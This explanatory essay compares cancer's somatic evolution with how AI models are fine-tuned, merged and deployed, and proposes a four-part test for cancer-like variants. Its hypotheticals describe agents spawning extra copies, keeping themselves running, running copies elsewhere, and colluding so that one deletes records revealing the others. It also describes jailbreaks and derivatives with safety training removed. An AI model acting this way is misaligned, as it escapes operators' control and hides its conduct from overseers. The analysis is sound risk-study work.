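# Cancer as evolution among body cells, and cancer-like variants of deployed AI models

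## Cancer as evolution inside the body, and how AI models are copied and changed

Cancer is a group of diseases in which some of the body's own cells multiply without the usual restraint and invade tissue where they do not belong. The cells of a tumour descend from a cell that once worked normally, but differ from it because of inherited changes that built up over many divisions. Biologists call this process somatic evolution, meaning change over time in the mix of cells within one body, caused by mutation and by some cells multiplying more than others.

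AI models also have descendants, because when a developer publishes a language model, other people retrain it, compress it or combine it with other models, then publish the results, which others can change again. Some of these descendants lack the original's safety training. Some agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) run for months, and their behavior may change as their stored notes accumulate. Several writers have compared AI systems to cancer. Whether the comparison holds for a particular descendant of a model depends on what varies, what later copies inherit, and what multiplies at whose expense.

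### From a first mutation to a tumour

Before a cell divides, it copies its DNA, the long molecule that carries the instructions for building and running the cell. Each daughter cell receives one copy. A mutation is a change in those instructions. Copying errors, radiation and some chemicals cause mutations. If the cell fails to repair the change before it divides, its daughters inherit it, and so do their daughters. All the cells descended from a single cell form a clone.

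Most mutations in a body cell have no effect on how fast its descendants multiply. A driver mutation is one that gives a cell line a growth or survival advantage. Fitness is the measure of that advantage: the average number of successors that a cell of one type leaves after a generation, relative to the cells around it. In healthy adult tissue the average stays close to 1, because new cells roughly replace the ones that die. Selection is the shift in the mix of cells that follows when types differ in fitness. If a mutant type has fitness 1 + s and its neighbours have fitness 1, the ratio R of mutant to normal cells after t generations is

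R(t) = R(0) × (1 + s)^t

If the mutant starts as one cell in a million, its descendants will equal the normal cells in number after about 145 generations with a 10 percent advantage (s = 0.1), or about 1,390 generations with a 1 percent advantage.

The formula describes averages, but a new mutation begins in a single cell, which may die. Suppose each mutant cell divides with probability 0.55 or dies with probability 0.45. It then leaves 1.1 successors on average, the same 10 percent advantage. The chance that the first cell's line eventually dies out is still 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82 percent. A favourable mutation may therefore have to arise several times before one line survives.

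Nowell (1976), an American pathologist, gave the first full statement of cancer as evolution in *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations*. He proposed that most tumours start from one cell and grow more dangerous through repeated rounds of mutation and selection. He credited parts of the idea to others, including researchers who had traced "stemlines" of tumour cells by their chromosomes in the 1950s. In his model, a change in one normal cell partly frees it from the controls on growth. Its descendants outgrow their neighbours while their chromosomes still look normal. These cells make more genetic errors than healthy ones, so variants keep appearing. Nearly all the variants die because their metabolism works less well or the immune system destroys them. Occasionally one multiplies faster than the rest of the tumour, and its descendants become the majority until a fitter variant appears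 among them. After enough rounds, the tumour can invade neighbouring tissue and seed new growths elsewhere.

Nowell's most detailed example was chronic granulocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer now usually called chronic myeloid leukaemia. In 85 to 90 percent of typical cases, the leukaemic cells carried the same abnormality, the Philadelphia chromosome, which forms when two chromosomes exchange pieces. Nowell speculated that this exchange alters the control of division in one bone marrow stem cell, which then gives rise to the leukaemic clone. The disease usually stayed fairly mild for several years. By the time it entered its fast final phase, a new subpopulation of cells had often taken over. These cells still carried the Philadelphia chromosome, a sign that they descended from the original clone. In nearly every case they had also gained a second Philadelphia chromosome, an extra chromosome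 8, or an extra copy of the long arm of chromosome 17.

By 1976, independent lines of evidence already strongly supported the idea that a tumour grows from a single cell. In many tumours, every cell had the same abnormal set of chromosomes. Each cell in a woman's body uses only one of her two X chromosomes. In normal tissue the choice varies from cell to cell, but all the cells of a given tumour typically used the same one. Tumours of antibody-producing cells almost always made one uniform antibody, as a single clone would.

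The evidence for stepwise selection was weaker. Researchers had examined most tumours only once, so they had to infer the sequence of changes. Nowell conceded that a correlation between chromosome damage and malignancy does not prove that one causes the other, and that some colleagues preferred to explain tumour progression by changes in gene activity without any change in the genes. To allow for that explanation, he defined a "mutant" as any cell population with altered, heritable characteristics, whatever the mechanism.

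Later work has supported the core of the model. In the review *Clonal evolution*, Mel Greaves and Carlo Maley judge that modern genomics has validated the evolutionary view, and they compare cancer clones to single-celled organisms that reproduce asexually. However, tumours do not always follow a simple succession of one dominant type after another. The review *Biomarkers of Response to Neoadjuvant Androgen Deprivation in Localised Prostate Cancer* explains that when several cells gain similar advantages at about the same time, their lines can coexist. A tumour therefore often contains several competing subclones. Treatment adds another source of selection, because a drug that kills most subclones leaves the resistant ones to regrow.

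This growth is harmful inside a body because a body works only while its cells limit their own growth for one another's benefit. In Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It*, Athena Aktipis therefore describes cancer as cheating among cooperating cells.

### What people can copy and change in an AI model

In an invented example, a company trains a language model called Alder and releases it as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its numerical parameters, or weights. Alder is the parent model. A software firm trains Alder further on conversations about medical appointments and publishes the result as Alder-Clinic. Alder-Clinic is a derivative, a model made by changing, compressing or combining the weights of existing models. A doctor's surgery then runs Alder-Clinic on its own server to handle bookings. This running copy is an instance,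 with its own memory and its own context (the text it is currently working from). If a hundred surgeries run the same file, there are a hundred instances but only one derivative.

The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns input text into output. If Alder has 8 billion of them at two bytes each, they fill a 16-gigabyte file. Computers copy such a file exactly and can check that every bit matches. Unlike DNA mutations, which arise largely by accident, changes to a model's weights nearly always happen because somebody ran a program to make them.

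Fine-tuning is the most familiar such program: further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, which nudges the weights until the output looks more like the new examples. An adapter gets a similar effect more cheaply. The trainer leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them. In the common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a table of weights W becomes

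W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table of numbers and A a short, wide one. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and an inner width of 16, the correction needs 131,072 numbers in place of about 16.8 million, or 0.8 percent as many. It fits in a small separate file, which a user can attach to Alder, detach again, or add permanently into the weights.

Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks Alder's file from 16 gigabytes to roughly 4, small enough for many laptops. The rounding alters almost every weight a little, and nobody can recover the exact originals from the compressed file. Most users want a compressed model to behave as the original does, but *State of Open Models in 2026* (theCUBE Research, 2026) advises companies to test compressed versions separately because their behaviour and security may differ.

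A merge combines the weights of two or more models. In the simplest form it takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding numbers,

W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

with α between 0 and 1. The two models need the same internal layout, and the method works best when they descend from a common parent. Someone might merge Alder-Clinic with a Spanish-language fine-tune of Alder in the hope of getting a booking assistant that speaks Spanish. A cancer cell ordinarily has one parent, so the asexual picture of tumour evolution has no good counterpart to a merge.

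The remaining two changes do not alter the weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The surgery's prompt might include its opening hours and a rule against giving medical advice. Persistent memory is the notes, records or skills that an agent keeps from one session to the next. The surgery's instance might record that one patient prefers mornings, or that staff usually approve a certain kind of exception.

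| Change | Where it sits | Which later copies carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Every copy of the derivative; anything made from it starts with the change, though further training can weaken or undo it |
| Adapter | A separate small file | Only copies that include the file, unless someone has added it into the weights |
| Compression | The weights, rounded | Every copy of the compressed version; the original stays as it was |
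| Merge | The weights, combined | Every copy of the merged model, with a mixture of traits from all its parents |
| System prompt | The operator's settings | Any instance started with the same prompt; no one who merely downloads the weights |
| Persistent memory | The agent's stored notes | Later sessions of that agent, and new agents that receive the notes |

Nowell's loose definition of a mutant requires that descendants inherit a change but doesn't specify the mechanism. By that standard, a fine-tune of Alder clearly counts as a heritable variant. The surgery's notes count only if they reach other agents. If the firm copies them into every new booking agent, a bad habit in the notes can spread without any change to the model's weights. If each surgery's agent starts with an empty memory, the habit stays in one instance and disappears when someone erases its notes. Such a change is more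 like something that happens to a single cell during its life than like a mutation.

### How many models there are

The closest thing to a census of open models is a half-yearly survey by Hugging Face, the largest website for publishing them. The site released the survey, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), on 30 November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the survey, the site held more than 3 million public models. theCUBE Research gives 2.43 million for January 2026 and 2.96 million for August, an increase of about 2,500 a day.

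Few of these models see much use. In the same analysis, 85.6 percent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 percent of repositories (the site's term for a published project and its files) accounted for 99.2 percent of downloads. Applied to the August total, these shares give around 2.5 million nearly unused models and about 44,000 that account for almost all downloads. Fewer still are widely used as starting points. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 mainline open language models from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta.

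Sources disagree on how many of the rest are derivatives. The most popular parent is Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Hugging Face's August survey, as quoted by Constellation Research (2026), counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. By the end of November, 凤凰网 put the total at more than 170,000. This is consistent with the survey, since three to four months at that pace would bring the total to between 168,000 and 177,000. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement that Fortune (2026) reported in August, about twice Hugging Face's figure for the same month.

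The counting rule probably explains much of the gap. Lambert and Brand identify a derivative by a tag on its page that names the parent, then exclude models with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on personal computers. Even with these exclusions, a burst of spam distorted their figures for June 2024. The stricter rule seems better for a comparison with cancer, because a repackaged copy with the same behaviour adds to the population without adding a new variant.

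Derivatives also have derivatives. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train builds, was the third-largest source of derivatives in the August survey, and many of its builds extend the Qwen line. In the invented example, somebody might download a compressed build of Alder like those Unsloth publishes and never use the original. Public counts miss some derivatives, because a company that fine-tunes a model for its own product need not publish the result. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese open model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

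These totals don't measure harm. Most derivatives presumably behave in ways the parent model's developer would be content with, and versions whose makers deliberately removed the safety training need to be counted separately.

### Earlier comparisons of AI with cancer

Most writing that compares AI to cancer consists of internet forum essays from 2025 and 2026, which have little to do with model derivatives. One is a fable about superintelligence in which bacteria fear that one of them will throw off its limits on growth and devour the rest. The author replies that cells achieved far more by organising into bodies than any unrestrained cell has. Another essay is about swarms of robots that build more robots. Its author conjectures that some robots will eventually abandon the common goal, escape detection and replicate, but bases the claim that this is inevitable only on the analogy, without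 estimating how often robots would defect or how many a monitor would catch. A third essay reverses the comparison by treating a cancer cell as an agent that has lost contact with the body's goals. Its author asks whether restoring the signals between cells might work better than killing the cancer cells.

In *Evolutionary AI Control*, a more technical preprint from November 2026, Cadotte analyses populations of AI agents that reproduce and pass on changes, using cancer as a model of how controls on growth can fail.

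## Cooperation and cheating among cells, and a test for cancer-like AI variants

If cancer is cheating, cancer cells must be breaking some rules. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) identified five forms of cooperation that complex bodies depend on: cells limit their own division, die when they are damaged or surplus, share resources, do specialised jobs and maintain the material around them. *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) added a sixth, which is that cells stay close to one another.

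Aktipis and colleagues define cheating as a breakdown of shared rules that gives the cheating cell a fitness advantage. Cheating in this sense requires no intention. The "rules" are the ways genes normally make cells behave, and the advantage typically comes from benefiting from cooperation without contributing to it.

Most of these forms of cheating match one or more of the hallmarks of cancer, a list of abilities that most human tumours acquire. Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg published the first list, with six entries, in 2000. A 2011 update raised the number to eight, according to Cell Press' *A framework for understanding (and researching) what causes human cancers*, and Hanahan's latest review, *Hallmarks of cancer* (2026), covers nine. Some cancers develop without all of these abilities. Leukaemias, for example, may not need new blood vessels or the ability to invade (Hanahan and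 Weinberg, *Biological hallmarks of cancer*, 2017).

### The six forms of cooperation

**Limiting division.** Cells in an adult body rarely divide, apart from stem cells, their immediate descendants and cells in a few tissues such as the liver. Signals from other cells briefly switch division on, and brake proteins hold it back. Hanahan and Weinberg describe how cancer cells escape both controls. Some carry a mutation that leaves a growth signal permanently on. Others lose a brake such as the p53 protein, whose gene is mutated in about 40 percent of human cancers. Telomeres, the repeated stretches of DNA at the ends of chromosomes, also limit division. They shorten each time a cell divides, until the cell stops dividing or dies. Many advanced tumours rebuild their telomeres. Cheating on this form of cooperation therefore accounts for three hallmarks of cancer: sustained growth signals, evasion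 of growth suppressors and unlimited division.

**Controlled death.** A damaged or unneeded cell can destroy itself by apoptosis. Enzymes break up its contents, and neighbouring cells absorb the fragments. The process takes less than an hour. A cancer cell that disables apoptosis survives with its damage and can keep dividing. This hallmark of cancer is called "resisting cell death".

**Sharing resources.** Cells deep inside a body depend on the blood for oxygen and food. A cluster of cancer cells typically stops growing when the nearest capillary is more than 200 micrometres (0.2 mm) away. Most solid tumours get past this limit by releasing signals that make new blood vessels grow towards them. Many also switch to a wasteful metabolism and take up far more sugar, which doctors can see on a PET scan. The growth of new blood vessels and altered metabolism are both hallmarks of cancer.

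**Division of labour.** Skin cells and nerve cells carry the same DNA but use different parts of it, and most cells stop dividing once they have specialised. Cancer cells often fail to specialise or lose the specialisation they had. The 2000 and 2011 lists of cancer hallmarks had no separate entry for this failure, and Aktipis and colleagues argued in 2015 that one was missing. In 2022, Hanahan proposed "unlocking phenotypic plasticity" as an emerging hallmark. The Jackson Laboratory's *The Hallmarks of Cancer* (2026) describes it as tumour cells' ability to move back and forth between specialised and less specialised states. *Chaperone-mediated autophagy as a regulator of hallmarks of cancer* (Tiwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists it as the ninth full hallmark. Maley and colleagues count the addition as support for their framework. The support seems modest, because pathologists already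 graded tumours by how much specialisation remained, and the disagreement was about whether to list the loss separately.

**Maintaining the surroundings.** Cells sit in a scaffold of proteins called the extracellular matrix, and a healthy body also clears away waste and dead cells. Cancer cells release enzymes that dissolve the scaffold, and acid from their metabolism damages it further. This helps them invade nearby tissue. Maley and colleagues suggest that fibroblasts, the cells that build much of the scaffold, could in theory also cheat by no longer building it and using the resources to reproduce. If tumours commonly do this, the list may lack another hallmark.

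**Staying in place.** Cells that stay together after dividing can exchange benefits, mostly with close relatives. A cancer cell that detaches and settles elsewhere breaks this arrangement. In 2015, Aktipis and colleagues matched the hallmark of invasion and metastasis (the spread of a cancer to distant sites) with damage to the surroundings, but admitted that metastasis fitted badly. Metastasis fits better under the sixth form.

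Staying together also has a drawback. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis 2015) describes simulations in which cooperators did better than every rival strategy when they could leave partners who cheated. Cells fixed in a tissue can't leave, so a body needs ways to find and remove cheating cells, such as the immune system.

Aktipis and colleagues searched for reports of cancer-like growths in seven lineages that evolved complex bodies independently, to see whether the framework applied beyond humans and mice. Wherever such growths occurred, they found excess growth and disorganised or unspecialised cells. For example, a "fluffy" strain of the mould *Aspergillus nidulans* forms a fast-growing mass that ignores growth inhibitors and overruns neighbouring colonies. They found resource cheating and damage to the surroundings only in animals and plants.

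This is good evidence that growths of this kind are widespread, but weaker evidence for the separate forms of cheating. The team mostly inferred those forms from descriptions of how a growth looked, and often couldn't tell whether cells had divided too much or died too little. Also, few people have looked for tumours in some of the groups that seem free of them.

### Why cheating pays

A public goods game shows why cooperation is hard to maintain even when everyone gains from it. Each of N cells can pay a cost c towards something that benefits the whole group, such as a growth factor, a protein that prompts nearby cells to divide. A multiplier r, larger than 1 but smaller than N, turns the contributions into a larger total, which all the cells share equally whether or not they paid. If n cells contribute, the payoffs given by Morison, Fic and colleagues (2024), in *Public Goods Games in Disease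 Evolution and Spread*, are

payoff of a cheat = r × c × n / N

payoff of a cooperator = (r × c × n / N) − c

If 10 cells each contribute 1 unit to a shared pool that is tripled and divided equally, each receives 3, for a payoff of 2 after subtracting its contribution. If one cell stops contributing, the other nine contributions produce 27, so every cell receives 2.7. The cheat's payoff is then 2.7, while each of its neighbours gets 1.7.

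| Cheats among 10 cells | Each cooperator gets | Each cheat gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 12 |
| 7 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 10 | – | 0 | 0 |

A cell that contributes one unit gets back only 0.3 of it, so it gains 0.7 by stopping, however many others have stopped. But once four cells cheat, even the cheaters get less than the 2 units each cell got when all of them cooperated.

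Cheating spreads by selection only if higher payoffs lead to more descendants. *The prisoner's dilemma as a cancer model* (West, Hasnain and colleagues, 2015) simulates this with 1,000 cells that meet in pairs. Two healthy cells get 3 each, and two cancer cells get 1 each. When a cancer cell meets a healthy one, the cancer cell gets 5 and the healthy cell gets nothing. At every step one cell dies and another divides, and cells with higher payoffs are more likely to divide.

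Under these rules, a lone cancer cell gets an average payoff of 5 and its healthy neighbours about 3. When half the cells are cancerous, the averages fall to about 3 for cancer cells and 1.5 for healthy ones. When almost all are cancerous, a cancer cell averages about 1, which is less than the healthy cells got at the start. The simulated tumour grows quickly at first and then slows, as real tumours tend to. This match is weak evidence for the model, because West and colleagues chose the payoffs instead of measuring them, and the growth of a cell type running out of room will slow under many other rules.

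Real benefits also don't follow a fixed multiplier. Morison and colleagues note that a growth factor's effect often rises slowly at low concentrations, then steeply, and then levels off. This allows cheats and cooperators to coexist, as they did in work the review cites on pancreatic cancer cells in mice. Breaking a rule can even hurt the cell that breaks it. When food is short, healthy cells pause dividing to avoid damage, but cancer cells often keep dividing. Maley and colleagues describe how fasting before chemotherapy may exploit this difference, because the drugs attack dividing cells.

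Bodies survive despite these incentives because they have several layers of protection against cheating cells. Aktipis argues that any large cooperative system needs such layers, even if its members are genetically identical. Some layers slow evolution among the cells. In many tissues, only a small number of stem cells can keep dividing, so few mutations can start a lasting line of cells.

### Comparing cells with a deployed AI service

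Suppose the firm that made Alder-Clinic starts hosting the booking service itself. A hundred instances share the firm's servers, a patient database and a set of software tools. A control program sets how many instances run, and each instance has a role, such as taking bookings or sending reminders. The comparison below and the four-part test that follows are this reference's own proposals.

| Cooperation among cells | Counterpart in the service | What a breach would look like | Fit |
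|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting division | A cap on the number of instances | An agent starts extra copies | Partial |
| Controlled death | Shutdown after a fault or a finished task | An agent keeps itself running | Forced |
| Sharing resources | A share of the computing time | An agent takes more and slows the others | Close |
| Division of labour | Assigned roles | A reminder agent starts giving medical advice | Partial |
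| Maintaining the surroundings | Upkeep of shared data and tools | An agent uses other agents' records but leaves its own incomplete | Close |
| Staying in place | Working only on permitted machines and accounts | An agent runs a copy elsewhere | Forced |

The comparison works best for computing time, which is limited and needed by every instance, so what one takes the others lose. The firm can also meter it, much as a doctor can measure a tumour's sugar uptake. Maintaining shared data fits the public goods game well, because accurate records take effort to write and help every instance, including those that write none. Both comparisons are incomplete, though, because a cell can use the resources it saves to divide, whereas an instance doesn't usually get copied more for saving effort or taking extra computing time.

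The cap on instances serves the same purpose as the limits on cell division. Because cells descend from single-celled organisms that reproduced independently, and still contain the machinery to do so, a cell can start dividing as soon as a mutation breaks a control. An instance of Alder-Clinic, however, can't copy itself unless somebody has given it access to the model file, a machine that can run it, and permission to start a program there.

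Instances with the same weights do different jobs because they have different system prompts, much as cells with the same DNA do different jobs because different genes are active. The likeness ends when the role breaks down. Most cells stop dividing when they specialise, so a loss of specialisation often goes with renewed growth. A reminder agent that starts giving medical advice may be dangerous, but the failure does not make it multiply.

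Shutdown is a poor match for apoptosis because a cell carries out apoptosis itself, using machinery it already contains, while an operator normally stops an AI instance from outside, which is closer to an immune cell killing its target. Comparing a cell that stays in place to an agent that works within a permitted environment is also forced. Cells stay together because closeness lets them cooperate, but a firm restricts where its agents can work mainly for security, and agents can cooperate over a network from different continents. A migrating cell also leaves its old position, whereas a copied program can run in both places.

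All six comparisons are about instances that run side by side in one service, but most derivatives don't run that way. If someone downloads Alder, changes it and runs the result on a laptop, that derivative uses none of the firm's servers or shared records, so it has no service rules to break. Anyone who claims that it resembles cancer has to identify some other larger system that it depends on.

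### A four-part test

The biology suggests four conditions that a variant should meet before anyone calls it cancer-like:

1. It descends from the parent model.
2. Later copies inherit the change that sets it apart.
3. That change increases its copying or helps it persist.
4. It harms a larger system that it belongs to and draws on.

The first condition distinguishes a cancer from an invader. In cellular slime moulds, separate cells gather into a temporary body, so a cheat may be unrelated to the cells around it. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that such a cheat might be better described as a parasite than a tumour. By the same reasoning, an unrelated company's model that attacked the booking service would not be cancer-like, however much damage it did.

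The second condition excludes temporary behaviour. Cells near a wound divide quickly, then stop when the growth signals fade. To test a model for an inherited change, an investigator could start a new copy with only the weights and files that are normally copied with the variant, then see whether the altered behaviour appears.

The third condition comes from the definition of cheating, which requires a fitness advantage. It includes persistence because a tumour can grow when its cells die less often, even if they divide no faster. The right comparison is with a similar variant that lacks the change. A derivative might have a million downloads only because its parent was popular, so an investigator couldn't infer the effect of the change from that number. This condition also excludes variants that only waste resources or neglect their role. Aktipis and colleagues make a similar point about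 cells, that cheating over resources, labour or surroundings without extra division or survival could damage a tissue without producing a tumour.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. It requires someone to name the larger system, show what the variant takes from it and show what damage follows. In a human cancer the larger system is the patient, but for an AI variant the choice of system is disputable and can determine whether the variant counts as cancer-like. A similar difficulty arises in biology with crested cacti, whose stems grow broad, flat and disorganised, probably because of mutations, viruses or injury. Aktipis and colleagues class these growths as cancer-like, and a botanist asking about normal growth would consider them defects, but collectors prize them and consider them an improvement.

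The test doesn't require a variant to break all six rules in the table, since a tumour doesn't need to have every hallmark. It also leaves out invasion and metastasis, which doctors use to distinguish cancers from benign growths. A variant that met the test might therefore resemble an early or harmless growth more than an advanced cancer.

Two ordinary cases should fail the test. The first is Alder-Clinic, assuming that Alder's licence permits the fine-tune and that the model works as intended. As a fine-tune of Alder, it meets the first two conditions. It may well meet the third too, because surgeries run it for its skill with appointments and would have less use for plain Alder. Although it draws on Alder's weights, it fails the fourth condition because the company released them for this kind of use and a working booking assistant doesn't damage the service it belongs to. Permission alone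 would not be enough for it to fail, however. If an authorised fine-tune turned out to corrupt the shared patient database, the fourth condition would need reassessing.

The second case is a one-off jailbroken conversation. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse. Suppose a patient uses one to make the booking assistant explain how to forge a prescription. The weights stay the same, so if the service stores nothing from the conversation, the altered behaviour ends when the conversation does, and the case fails the second condition. It also fails the third, because the conversation doesn't create more copies of the assistant or keep this one running.

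The forged prescription could still hurt someone, so the test does not measure danger. If the patient posted the prompt online and thousands of people used it, the prompt would be copied and the harm would grow, but the model would stay unchanged. The verdict on the second condition could change if an agent saved the jailbreak in its persistent memory.

### When cheats cooperate with one another

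Cells that cheat the body can still cooperate among themselves. A tumour's new blood vessels supply many of its cells, including cells that did not help attract them. Some small secondary growths stay the same size for long periods. Aktipis and colleagues think this may reflect renewed limits on division or control over cell death within the growth. Maley and colleagues cite evidence that cancer cells travelling in clusters can be better at founding new tumours.

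Cooperation among partly transformed cells could let them form a dangerous tumour before any one of them has all the necessary abilities. Morison and colleagues summarise a 2006 argument by Robert Axelrod's group that these cells can help each other because growth signals and new blood vessels benefit neighbours as well as the cells that produce or attract them. This cooperation can also be a weakness. In a 2021 study that the same review describes, Marco Archetti engineered some cancer cells to stop making a growth factor while still benefiting from what other cancer cells made, and the tumour population as a whole multiplied more slowly.

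If AI variants worked together in a similar way, testing them one at a time could miss the problem. For example, the booking service might contain three modified agents. The first obtains extra computing time, the second starts new instances of all three, and the third deletes the records that would reveal them. The first and third multiply even though only the second makes copies. The third and fourth conditions would then have to apply to the group, by testing whether the agents spread more together than they would separately and whether together they harm the service.

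Such cooperation requires variants to have regular contact and something to share. Agents that use the same tools and records have both, but two derivatives on laptops owned by strangers normally have neither. Someone could still combine the derivatives' traits by merging the models, whereas cancer cells mostly have to live next to each other to pool their abilities.

Maley and colleagues suggest that doctors might weaken a tumour by disrupting its cooperating cells' ability to stay together, but warn that the loosened cells could spread. A firm that cut the connections between its AI agents would face a comparable risk only if the agents could already run somewhere else.

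## How many changes it takes: cancer mutations and the removal of safety training

Cancer becomes much more common as people age. In the early 1950s, before anyone could sequence a gene, several researchers used the steepness of that rise to estimate how many separate changes turn a normal cell into a cancer. A similar count matters for AI models, because it could take one change or many to turn an open-weight model that refuses harmful requests into a derivative that complies with them.

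### Estimating the number of changes from death rates

In *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (1954), Armitage and Doll plotted deaths from 17 types of cancer in England and Wales against age. Between the ages of 25 and 74, death rates from cancers of the stomach, bowel and pancreas rose with roughly the sixth power of age. The fitted exponents in this group ranged from 4.97 to 6.48. A year earlier, C. O. Nordling had found a similar pattern for all cancers in men combined and proposed that a cell becomes cancerous after seven successive mutations.

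In the mathematical appendix, Armitage and Doll show why several changes would produce such a curve. Suppose a line of cells must undergo k changes in a fixed order, and that each change has a small, constant probability per year, written p₁, p₂ and so on. By age t, the chance that any particular change has happened is about its yearly probability times t. The chance that the first k − 1 changes have all happened is therefore about p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ₋₁ × t^(k−1). Those changes could have come in (k − 1)! equally likely orders, and only one order counts, so the result must be divided by (k − 1)!. The last change then has to happen in the current year, which has probability pₖ. With N cell lines in the body, the yearly incidence is

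incidence at age t ≈ N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ × t^(k−1) / (k − 1)!

Suppose a tissue has 100 million cell lines, a cancer needs six changes, and each change has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. The formula gives about 2 new cases per 100,000 people a year at age 30 and about 65 at age 60. Doubling the age multiplies the incidence by 2⁵, or 32. If the cancer needed seven changes, the factor would be 2⁶, or 64. If it needed only one, the formula would reduce to N × p₁, without t, and a 60-year-old would have the same yearly risk as a 30-year-old. The exponent is one less than the number of changes, so an exponent of five or six suggests six or seven changes.

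Several common cancers did not fit the line, including those of the breast, cervix, lung and prostate. Armitage and Doll attributed this to rates that vary over a lifetime because of hormones, smoking or exposure at work. In their model, an exposure that speeds up the first change does most harm early in life, because the altered cells then have decades to undergo the rest. An exposure that speeds up a late change does most harm later in life, when more cells have already undergone the earlier ones.

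Armitage and Doll tested the model on cancer of the penis, assuming that the first of seven changes happens only while the foreskin is present. The model predicted that men circumcised at around 11 would have 77 percent of the usual risk, and the estimate from hospital records was 67 percent. But only two of the cancer patients had been circumcised between the ages of 6 and 16, and Armitage and Doll called the close agreement largely coincidental.

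They also cautioned that fewer than seven changes could produce the same curve if the rate of one of them rose with age. This could happen if cells with the first change multiplied, leaving more cells in which the second could occur. Armitage and Doll (1957), in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis in Relation to the Age Distribution*, later developed an account with only two stages. Strokes, coronary thrombosis and stomach ulcers also become much more common with age, but nobody supposed that all of them needed seven cellular changes.

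The 1954 paper did not assume that the changes were mutations. Doll told Weiss that this caution was deliberate, according to Weiss's editorial for the paper's fiftieth anniversary, *Multistage carcinogenesis* (2004). The mathematics requires only that the changes be distinct, stable and in a fixed order, so in principle it could also describe changes to an AI model's weights if they occurred at steady, independent rates.

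### Retinoblastoma and modern counts

The clearest case of a small count is retinoblastoma, a cancer of the retina that mostly affects young children. Some children inherit a tendency to it and often develop tumours in both eyes. Others have no family history and usually get a single tumour, at a later age. In 1971 the American geneticist Alfred Knudson proposed that a tumour requires two changes in both groups, but children in the first group are born with one of them in every cell. He had records of only 48 patients, according to *Theoretical Study of Retinoblastoma in the Hereditary and Non-hereditary Processes*.

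*The ninth Gordon Hamilton-Fairley memorial lecture. Hereditary cancers* sets out the evidence. Among children with tumours in both eyes, the share not yet diagnosed fell by a constant proportion per unit of time, as expected if each child needed only a single random event to develop the disease. For children with a tumour in one eye, the curve bent as expected if two such events were needed. The number of tumours per carrier also fitted a random distribution with an average of three. That distribution would leave about 5 percent of carriers with no tumour, and a few carriers do escape the disease.

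Knudson later suggested that the two events disable the two copies of one gene, which geneticists later identified as *RB1*. *Second hit impels oncogenesis of retinoblastoma* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports direct evidence for the second event from retinal tissue grown from patients' cells. Retinoblastoma therefore supports counting changes, and shows that the number still needed depends on what a cell has inherited. Likewise, an AI model derived from one whose safety training has already been removed starts with that change in place.

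DNA sequencing offers another way to count driver mutations. Some mutations in a gene alter the protein it encodes, while others are silent. Researchers can use the number of silent mutations to estimate how many altering ones would occur by chance. Suppose they expect 100 altering mutations by chance in a set of cancer genes across 50 tumours, but find 250. Selection presumably favoured the extra 150, an average of three driver mutations per tumour.

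Iñigo Martincorena's group applied this method to thousands of tumours in *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues*. *Estimating the Frequency of Single Point Driver Mutations across Common Solid Tumours* gives the group's average as about four drivers per tumour, and also cites a study by Cristian Tomasetti's group that found only a few sequential mutations in lung and bowel cancers. Martincorena's averages for individual cancer types ranged from less than one in thyroid and testicular tumours to more than ten in some others. A thyroid tumour with no counted drivers may still have started with a change that the method missed, because it counts small changes in protein-coding DNA and not rearranged chromosomes, such as the Philadelphia chromosome, or heritable changes in gene activity.

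### Driver mutations in healthy tissue

Healthy tissue can contain many driver mutations, even though drivers cause cancer. Martincorena (2019), in *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues*, summarises sequencing by his group and others which found that clones with mutations in well-known cancer genes colonise normal skin and oesophagus as people age. *A clinically annotated post-mortem approach to study multi-organ somatic mutational clonality* estimates that about 15 percent of healthy skin cells have a mutation in the gene *NOTCH1* and about 5 percent have one in *TP53*, the gene for the brake protein p53, which closely matches earlier estimates.

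The clones can be large. *Spatial constraints govern competition of mutant clones in human epidermis* examined cancer-free skin from the edges of surgical sites in ten skin cancer patients. In every patient, at least one clone covered more than about a tenth of the sampled skin. These patients were more prone to skin cancer than most people, but mutant clones also occur in other people. The review *Mutational Landscapes of Normal Skin and Their Potential Implications* reports that researchers have found clones with cancer drivers in nearly all normal tissues.

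Some biologists conclude that the state of the tissue matters more than the number of mutations. James DeGregori argues that stem cells in young, healthy tissue are already well suited to their surroundings, so most mutations make them less fit. Ageing, smoking and inflammation change those surroundings, so mutations that once made a cell less fit can help it compete. On this view, cancer becomes more common with age largely because selection changes, even if mutations accumulate steadily.

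Carlos Sonnenschein and Ana Soto go further, arguing that cancer is a breakdown in tissue organisation and that mutations are mostly a by-product. In their account, cells multiply unless the tissue restrains them. In a rat experiment from their laboratory, breast cells never exposed to a carcinogen formed tumours when placed in supporting tissue that had been exposed to one.

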